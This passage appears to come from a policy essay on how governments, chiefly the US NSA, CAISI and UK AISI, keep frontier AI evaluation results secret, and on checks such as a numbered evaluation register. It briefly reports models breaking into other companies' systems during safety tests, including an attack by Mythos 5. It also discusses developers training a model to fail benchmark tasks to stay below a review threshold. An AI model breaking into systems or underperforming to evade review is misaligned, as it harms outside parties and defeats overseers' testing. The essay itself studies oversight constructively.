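UK AISI publishes much more than CAISI does. It has reported on named models soon after their announcement, and it gave a detailed account of its own failure in July 2026. But it does not publish everything. In May 2024 it labelled the five models in a set of results only by colour, so readers could not tell which company had made which. In 2025 it wrote a dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, which it sent to the company.

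UK AISI's openness is largely a matter of policy, which ministers could change. Britain's freedom of information law also exempts information that comes from or relates to the intelligence agencies, however strong the public interest in disclosure. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of one of those agencies, so some of the institute's cyber research falls under this exemption.

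In Europe, the public can see the rules but little of what officials learn. The AI Act states its compute threshold and requires the European Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. But officials must protect companies' trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice publish summaries of their reports to the AI Office only if the summaries are needed to assess or reduce risk. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish its own evaluations.

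California keeps incident reports confidential, but state officials may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government. They must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, public safety and national security.

The federal framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly, so Americans have learned about this year's break-ins mainly from the companies involved and from journalists. Nolan reports that in August Meta became the third major developer to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. If a fourth company told only the government about a similar case, current federal rules would not require anyone to tell the public.

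### Good reasons for secrecy

Some test results would help attackers. If Heron can make a dangerous virus easier to produce, publishing that finding warns the public, but publishing the transcript could give attackers instructions. Testers can usually publish the conclusion and keep the transcript secret. With software flaws, they can also wait to publish until the flaws are repaired, as CAISI did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Waiting does the public little harm when the repair is quick, but much more when it takes years.

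Companies may also tell a government more if it promises not to publish. They can then share a half-finished result or an embarrassing mistake without alerting competitors or alarming investors. This is a strong reason to keep raw reports confidential for a time, but a weaker reason to hide that a test took place, since companies can get used to routine publication.

Officials also worry that companies will train models to stay just below a known threshold. Suppose the classified cyber benchmark has 200 tasks and a model qualifies for review when it completes 120. If Heron's maker knew the tasks, it could train Heron to fail enough of them. If it knew only the threshold, it could only guess how Heron would score. Keeping the tasks secret therefore prevents most of the cheating, and officials could publish the threshold with little risk.

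The risk of gaming is a weaker reason for secrecy while review is voluntary, because a company can avoid review by withholding its model from the government. It would be a much stronger reason if review became compulsory. The order also lets officials share their assessments with developers, the only people who could game them, but gives the public no access.

Compute thresholds are easier to evade, since a developer could stop training slightly below 10²⁵ operations to avoid Europe's extra duties. European legislators accepted this so that companies could know in advance whether the law applied to them, but they also let the Commission designate a dangerous model below the threshold for the same duties.

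### When the watchdog is also a spy

In early December 2026 the NSA had to decide how much to tell the public about AI and encryption. Much of the encryption that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. AI models had been getting better at this kind of mathematics.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports, without naming sources, that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had reportedly not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. VandeHei writes that these conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

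On 2 December the NSA, citing what companies had told it privately, called on organisations to switch faster to newer encryption. Eight technology companies supported the call. On the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption, but said that these did not affect the newer standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies had consulted the government on "what to disclose and when".

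The NSA protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Those two jobs conflict here, because the agency benefits if other countries keep using encryption it can read. It has put spying first before, as with the Windows flaw. This time it warned everyone, and sooner than the companies had expected, which is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that a spy agency will always keep a useful weakness to itself.

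Even so, the delay may have done harm. *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. If the agency could have given a useful warning in August, organisations lost about four months to prepare, and adversaries will keep any data they collected in that time. But an earlier warning might have helped those adversaries identify which line of research to pursue or steal. Outsiders would need to know what the companies had found by August to judge whether the delay was reasonable.

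The NSA may soon have many more such decisions to make, because it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests.

### Markets and embarrassment

The encryption warnings also unsettled investors. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official told people they did not have to hoard food. Officials had good reason to coordinate their statements with the companies, since earlier mixed messages had confused even security experts.

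A government could use the same reasoning to hold back almost any bad news. Protect Democracy notes in its complaint that two leading developers are preparing share offerings that could be among the largest ever. An official who had promised to keep America ahead in AI might prefer not to publish a poor test result just before one of these offerings, and investors would then buy shares without information the government had. Secrecy also gives officials and company staff a chance to trade on what they know. There is no public evidence that anyone has withheld a result for this reason or traded on one.

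Governments sometimes use secrecy to hide their own mistakes. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The government refused, arguing that the report would reveal military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted this argument without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment. American rules now forbid officials to use classification to prevent embarrassment, but the official who decides whether to classify a document may also be the one it would embarrass.

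A testing body may also want to hide its own embarrassing mistakes, such as missing a danger that later caused harm. UK AISI could have played down the attack that Mythos 5 carried out during its tests, but hiding it completely would have been difficult because outside developers noticed it. A failure inside a classified laboratory would be easier to hide because no outsiders would see it.

### Documented, reported and guessed

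There is strong evidence that the US government withholds information about frontier AI. More dramatic claims have at most a single news report behind them, and some have no evidence.

| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The government withheld the entire August framework | Its own reply to Protect Democracy | Documented |
| Developers privately told officials about progress against encryption | The NSA's warning | Documented |
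| Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports | Unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal* | Reported; CAISI published on a Chinese model weeks later |
| The NSA asked developers to pause encryption research | VandeHei, without named sources | Disputed by the NSA |
| The administration quietly rejected or pulled back several models | VandeHei, without naming sources, models or companies | A single report |
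| A government secretly has a more capable model than any company | None | Speculation |

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports the NSA's response to the reported pause. The claim about rejected models is plausible because the government openly restricted two Anthropic models in June, but that case does not show that there were several secret ones. Protect Democracy says the June directive gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

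A secret frontier model is much less likely. The US national intelligence budget, which also pays for satellites and spies, was about $76 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Matching Anthropic's current spending on compute would take more than a quarter of that. A secret project would also need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of researchers whose former colleagues would notice their absence.

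Governments have been more successful at keeping ideas secret. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out an encryption method. Academics independently published the same method four years later, and it became a foundation of internet security. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997. The discovery needed a few mathematicians and no large machines, so outsiders had nothing to notice.

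An intelligence agency could combine a secret idea with a commercial model to search for software flaws or weaknesses in a rival's encryption, without building a data centre that satellites could see. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but the public learns little from such announcements about how the buyers use the models.

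## How could anyone check that a government discloses what it knows?

Suppose CAISI reports that Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, completed 110 of 200 hacking tasks. Another laboratory with access to Heron could repeat the test to check the score. But CAISI might also have run a second test with better tools, seen Heron complete 190 tasks, and told nobody outside the government. Everything in the published report would still be true, and repeating the first test would not reveal the second.

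### Accurate but incomplete

An outsider with access to a model can check whether the findings a government has published about it are true. To check whether the government has published everything it ought to, the outsider also needs a list of everything officials have learned about the model, and the officials hold that list. Accurate reports can't prove that disclosure is complete, however many are published, although a single leaked report can prove that it is incomplete.

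An agency can mislead people without lying, for example by running ten tests and publishing only the three most reassuring results. Officials can also avoid having bad results to disclose by not running tests that might produce them. A disclosure rule would not prevent this, so a law would also have to require a minimum set of tests.

Auditors looking for a company's undeclared data centre have a similar problem, but a legislature can give them power over the company's records. A government largely decides for itself which of its own records to classify, so a useful check needs people or evidence that the officials concerned do not fully control.

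### Six checks and who can block them

| Check | What it can reveal | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee with clearance | Classified results, totals and budgets | The agency that writes the briefing; the committee's majority |
| Inspector general or government auditor | Internal records and findings that managers suppressed | An agency head, on security grounds; a president, by dismissal |
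| Court hearing an information request | That a record exists, and sometimes its text | An agency that won't confirm the record exists; a judge who accepts its reasons |
| Protected whistleblower | A concealment that nobody had thought to ask about | Officials who handle the complaint; fear of punishment |
| Another country's test of the same model | A result that contradicts the published one or fills a gap | The developer; either government |
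| The developer's own copy of the results | That a test took place, and what it found | The developer; a confidentiality agreement or government order |

Members of the US intelligence committees can read classified results, but they often depend on an agency to tell them which results exist, and they have difficulty telling anyone else what they learn. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from secret briefings that this was wrong but did not contradict him publicly, because the programme was classified. The public found out three months later, when an NSA contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents to journalists.

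An inspector general can go further than a committee by reading an agency's test logs and interviewing its staff. But the director of national intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence agencies' inspector general to protect vital security interests. The director must then give the committees reasons. A president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

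Courts can force an agency to list the documents it is withholding, even if the documents themselves stay secret. One such list, which Protect Democracy obtained in October 2026, showed that officials had sent 28 messages to AI developers. However, an agency can sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, and judges tend to accept plausible national security reasons for secrecy.

Of the six, only a whistleblower can help when outsiders don't know what to ask. The METR staff member who writes on Planned Obsolescence found that preparing questions for developers left no room to discover "unknown unknowns", and a committee that questions an agency has the same difficulty. American intelligence employees can lawfully take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general, but the law does not protect them if they give classified information to a newspaper. The official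 channel can also fail. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and Trump dismissed him the following year.

If UK AISI also tested Heron, it might find what CAISI had left out. Different results would not prove concealment, since the two institutes might have used different tools. Allies also rarely publish each other's secrets without permission, so the British government might discover an omission and not disclose it. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments in any new American oversight body, which would make a second assessment depend less on goodwill.

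When a government tests a commercial model, the best evidence for checking its disclosures is probably the developer's copy of the results. The developer knows that officials tested the model, and often knows what they found, so it can contradict a misleading report. But it has little reason to do so when the hidden result would hurt its sales. Developers also have no copy of what a government learns from models that the government builds or downloads.

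### A numbered register

A public register of evaluations would give outsiders part of the list they lack. It could work as follows:

1. Before a test starts, the agency gives it the next number in a single sequence and records the date, the kind of test and the exact version of the model.
2. The developer gets a signed receipt with that number.
3. The agency publishes the entry immediately, with a code in place of the developer's name if the model is still secret.
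4. When the test ends, the agency publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, which can itself stay classified. If the agency abandons the test, it records the reason.
5. If the agency later releases the report, anyone can calculate the fingerprint again and compare the two.

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file, such as a report. If somebody changes "failed" to "passed" in the report, the code changes completely. With a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to write a second report with the same code, or to work backwards from the code to the report.

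A very short report would be easy to guess, though. If it contained only Heron's score out of 200, an outsider could calculate the fingerprints of all 201 possible scores and find the match. The agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint, and revealing the number when it releases the report. It should also fingerprint each page separately, using a different random number for each, so that readers can check the pages it releases while others stay secret.

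Suppose Heron's second test was number 42. If officials later published the report with the score changed from 190 to 110, the fingerprints would not match. If they deleted the entry, the register would jump from 41 to 43, and Heron's maker would still have a receipt for 42. If they never finished the entry, a committee could ask why the test had been open for 200 days. The fingerprint would also help a whistleblower, because officials could not dismiss a leaked report as a forgery if the report matched the fingerprint.

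If the agency kept the register secret, outsiders could still estimate the number of tests from a few numbered receipts. Allied statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank production the same way, from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the highest number on k randomly chosen receipts is m, the usual estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. Five receipts with a highest number of 60 would suggest about 71 tests.

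The register would not expose a test that officials never entered. If CAISI and Heron's maker agreed to run a test without recording it, the sequence would have no gap and no receipt would exist. A fingerprint can also show only that nobody has changed a report since it was written, not that the report was honest.

A law could make unregistered tests less useful by forbidding officials to rely on them in any decision about a model. It could also require developers to report any government test they got no receipt for. An inspector general could compare the register with the agency's computing bills and staff hours. Officials who wanted a result only for their own information could still run a secret test if the developer cooperated, but more people would have to break the law.

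Medicine has used registers to deal with the same problem, because drug companies used to publish favourable trials and withhold others. Since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered in advance. American law also requires many trials to report results within a year of finishing. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that only 41 per cent of more than 4,000 trials had met that deadline, and about 64 per cent had reported at all. They could count the missing results only because the trials had been registered.

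### The chance of catching a concealment

Suppose officials conceal a finding about Heron. To use invented numbers, say a committee has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the concealment within a year, an inspector general 30 per cent and an information request 10 per cent. If the three checks use separate evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, or about half.

Now suppose all three checks rely on the same briefing from the agency, which contains a clue in only 30 per cent of cases. The inspector general always detects the clue, and the other two checks sometimes do. Each check has the same chance of success as before, but the committee and the information request now succeed only when the inspector general does. They therefore add nothing, and all three miss a concealment 70 per cent of the time.

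The agency could also write a more careful briefing. If it removed all the evidence in four out of five cases, and the checks kept their original chances of success only in the fifth, they would miss about 90 per cent of cases (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.504).

The last column of the table shows how much a year in which the checks find nothing should reassure someone who initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a concealment. It assumes that the checks never raise a false alarm.

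| Evidence the three checks use | Chance they all miss a concealment | Chance of a concealment after a year in which they find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sources | 50% | 11% |
| One briefing that contains a clue in 30% of cases | 70% | 15% |
| One briefing with the evidence removed in 80% of cases | 90% | 18% |

With the careful briefing, a year without bad news is hardly evidence of anything. Adding another committee to read the same briefing would not help much. But a fourth check with its own evidence, such as the developer's receipts, would reduce the 70 per cent miss rate to 56 per cent, even if it had only a 20 per cent chance of success.

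If each year's checks were independent of the last, a concealment would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting three years. Repeated checks help much less if the agency leaves the same thing out of every briefing. Developers may also replace a model within months, so even a discovery in the second year could come too late to affect how anyone used it.

### Software flaws: a count without a total

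The US government already has to report on one kind of dangerous technical secret. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Under a 2010 charter, officials from agencies that attack computer networks and agencies that defend them are supposed to decide together whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for their own use. Until 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and not in the way the charter required, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The public couldn't object because the process was secret until 2014. The government released the charter in 2016, after a lawsuit.

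Congress later required an annual report in two parts, according to congress.wiki's copy of the statute. The classified part gives the intelligence committees the numbers of flaws that officials reviewed, disclosed and excluded from review. The public part gives the number disclosed and the number known to have been repaired. Without the number reviewed, the public cannot work out what share of flaws officials keep secret.

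The first public appendix is a single page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that officials disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year. They disclosed 29 of these when they first reviewed them and had withheld the other ten in earlier years. The number repaired is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not track it.

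Officials have long said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. If they disclosed 90 per cent in 2023, the 29 new disclosures mean they reviewed about 32 flaws and kept three secret. If they disclosed only a third, they reviewed 87 and kept 58 secret. The appendix is consistent with either rate. Neither calculation includes flaws that are exempt from review, such as those an agency buys under a confidentiality agreement or gets from some foreign governments.

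The law required appendices going back to 2018, but by early 2025 ODNI had released only the one for 2023, which Senator Wyden published. Wyden's office said that even the classified reports did not give the committees enough information for proper oversight. The ten older flaws are more encouraging, because they suggest that officials release some secrets when they have to reconsider them every year.

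AI will give this process far more flaws to review. Agencies have five days to comment on each one, which is practical for a few dozen flaws but hardly for thousands, and Claude Mythos Preview alone found thousands. *After the Flood* (Jason Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret as AI discovers many more of them. Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser when the process became public. Under whatever process replaces this one, the government should publish how many flaws it reviewed as well as how many it disclosed. It should do the same for AI evaluations.

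### A weapons programme behind a treaty

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. The treaty banned developing such weapons but had no formal system for checking compliance, as The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* points out. In 1973 and 1974 Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat to hide the work inside a civilian biotechnology industry. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, estimates that at its peak it employed at least 50,000 people at 52 sites. Civilian work was never much more than 15 per cent of any site's activity.

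In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day, which contaminated meat could not explain.

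Insiders exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989, and a British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The visitors never got into the Ministry of Defence's own laboratories, which Davis thinks employed another 15,000 people.

Even the defectors could not give a complete account. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the most important decisions. In *Biohazard*, Alibek refers to "more than forty sites", while Davis counts 52. If the two were counting the same thing, even Alibek, a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat, did not know its full size. Zilinskas adds that the official documents are still classified and that later Russian officials again denied that the programme was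 offensive.

A large programme can therefore stay secret for years. Biopreparat hid the nature of its work for about 15, helped by a state that controlled the press and rarely let scientists leave. A democracy would find it much harder to hide 50,000 people, but it could copy the civilian cover. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether it is running an office assistant or attacking foreign networks. A treaty that let inspectors visit only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the 1991 visits.

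### The seeds that turned out to be innocent

Suspicion can also last for decades when a government has hidden nothing sinister. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that now help secure much of the web. A standard formula produced each curve from a starting number called a seed. Anyone could run the formula and confirm that a seed gave the published curve, so, as the cryptographer Valsorda explains, the curves were officially generated "verifiably at random". But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. If it had tried an enormous number of seeds and kept one that produced a curve with a secret weakness, that curve would still have passed the check.

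In 2019 NIST told the researcher Steve Weis that it had "no documents that are responsive" to a request about the seeds, according to correspondence he published in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. An NSA employee remembered making the seeds from a joke sentence about deserving a raise, so people spent years trying to guess the sentence.

The recollection was wrong. In October 2026, a Claude model worked out that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) describes. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds from dates in 1997 and 1998 (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026).

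This makes a deliberate weakness very unlikely. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds that each produced, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) options. Under the best-known theory of how it might have planted a weakness, it would have needed about 2⁷⁰ options, roughly a trillion times as many.

Valsorda's program finds 21 valid seeds at the times the NSA used, but the standards include only ten of them. Nobody knows why the other 11 are missing, although the calculation makes a generous allowance for some hidden selection.

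The random number standard that NIST and the NSA released in 2005–2006, and that NIST later withdrew, looked as opaque as the elliptic curves. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) recounts how leaked documents pointed to a real weakness in it. Researchers had shown years earlier that such a weakness was possible, but they could not show that anyone had planted it. A short record of how the NSA chose its numbers, published at the time, would have cleared the elliptic curves 26 years sooner. A refusal to publish one would have been a good reason to avoid the random number standard.

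The solution also depended on some luck, because the seeds were public and anyone could test a guess about their origin. If a report on Heron were missing, outsiders would have nothing to test, so the agency needs to publish the fingerprint before a dispute begins.

### Summaries, delays or inspections?

Mandatory public summaries would be the quickest improvement. An agency could report every three months how many evaluations it had started, finished, abandoned, published and withheld, and how many models had crossed a threshold. Secret programmes can produce such figures. ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* has given statistics on secret surveillance every year since 2014. It shows, for example, that FBI searches for Americans in one foreign-intelligence database fell from about 3 million in 2021 to under 60,000 in 2023.

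Totals count a trivial result and an alarming one equally. Agencies can also ignore the deadline, as ODNI did with its reports on software flaws. A law could let any member of the oversight committee publish the unclassified figures once they were late.

Delayed publication would give the public the actual findings. The US government normally declassifies important records after 25 years, with many exceptions, but that is too long for a model that may be obsolete in one year. A better rule would require the government to release the main conclusion when the model goes on sale and the full report a year after the test, unless a named official renewed the secrecy in writing. The quarterly summary would include the number of renewals. Officials might renew everything out of habit, so each renewal should require a new reason and approval from someone outside the testing agency. Delayed publication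 also works better with a register, because people have to know a report exists before they can demand it.

Nguyen and colleagues want the limits of classification set in advance, because officials classify more and more when those limits are undefined. The public ratings they propose would suit the first stage of delayed publication, but a rating alone would not show how many tests an agency had left out.

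International verification would be the most ambitious of the three, and so far it is better at checking companies than governments. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes audits, tamper-resistant records, devices in data centres and protection for whistleblowers. Power meters and network monitors could show how much computing a site did, but not what it was computing. Rival states could also run sensitive work in a neutral data centre that they built and guarded together. Expert opinion on whether verification hardware would work between hostile states ranges from achievable in two years with tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

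IFP wants CAISI and industry to develop such tools together, build a fully verifiable data centre and offer prizes for new methods. It also wants national AI institutes to work together on verification, and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's computing without its help. This research would be worth paying for even without a treaty, because a government could use some of these tools to check its own companies.

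Verification between states could also satisfy both governments without informing either public, for example if American and Chinese inspectors each learned what a laboratory in the other country could do but the findings stayed within government. Chip monitoring also wouldn't reveal a discovery that needed little computing, such as the one a few mathematicians made at GCHQ in 1973.

The proposal on Planned Obsolescence for "total research transparency" would go much further than any of these. Outsiders could see nearly everything that AI researchers at the participating companies saw, so the public could find out almost all of what a government knew about those companies' models. The proposal has the commercial and strategic drawbacks discussed earlier, and it would not reveal how an intelligence agency used the models afterwards.

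### What could stay secret

The public can hold a government accountable without seeing everything it knows. People mainly need to know what the disclosure rules are, how often officials apply them, and who decided to withhold a result.

| Information | Who should see it, and when |
|---|---|
| Rules, thresholds and legal authority | Everyone, before officials apply them |
| That a test took place, and its general subject | Everyone, when the test starts |
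| The name of an unreleased model and its developer | The committee at once; everyone when the model goes on sale or after a year |
| Whether the model crossed a threshold | Everyone, when the model goes on sale or officials restrict it |
| Number of results withheld, and who approved it | Everyone, every three months |
| Test questions, attack methods and full transcripts | Cleared examiners; everyone else once they are no longer dangerous |
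| Intelligence sources and particular operations | The committee and the inspector general |

Sometimes even the conclusion is dangerous to publish. If officials discovered that Heron could break a widely used form of encryption, a one-line announcement might tell attackers where to look. Officials could leave the entry's result blank for 90 days while companies made repairs, as long as the entry and the fingerprint were public. After that, a judge or an inspector general, rather than the agency, should decide whether to extend the delay.

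A government's use of its own models would be the hardest thing to check. If an intelligence agency ran a copy of Heron in its own data centre, no developer would have a record of what the agency learned. The oversight committee would need technical staff who could read the computer logs themselves and choose which ones to examine. A committee that saw only the agency's briefing could miss concealment, as the three checks did 70 or 90 per cent of the time.
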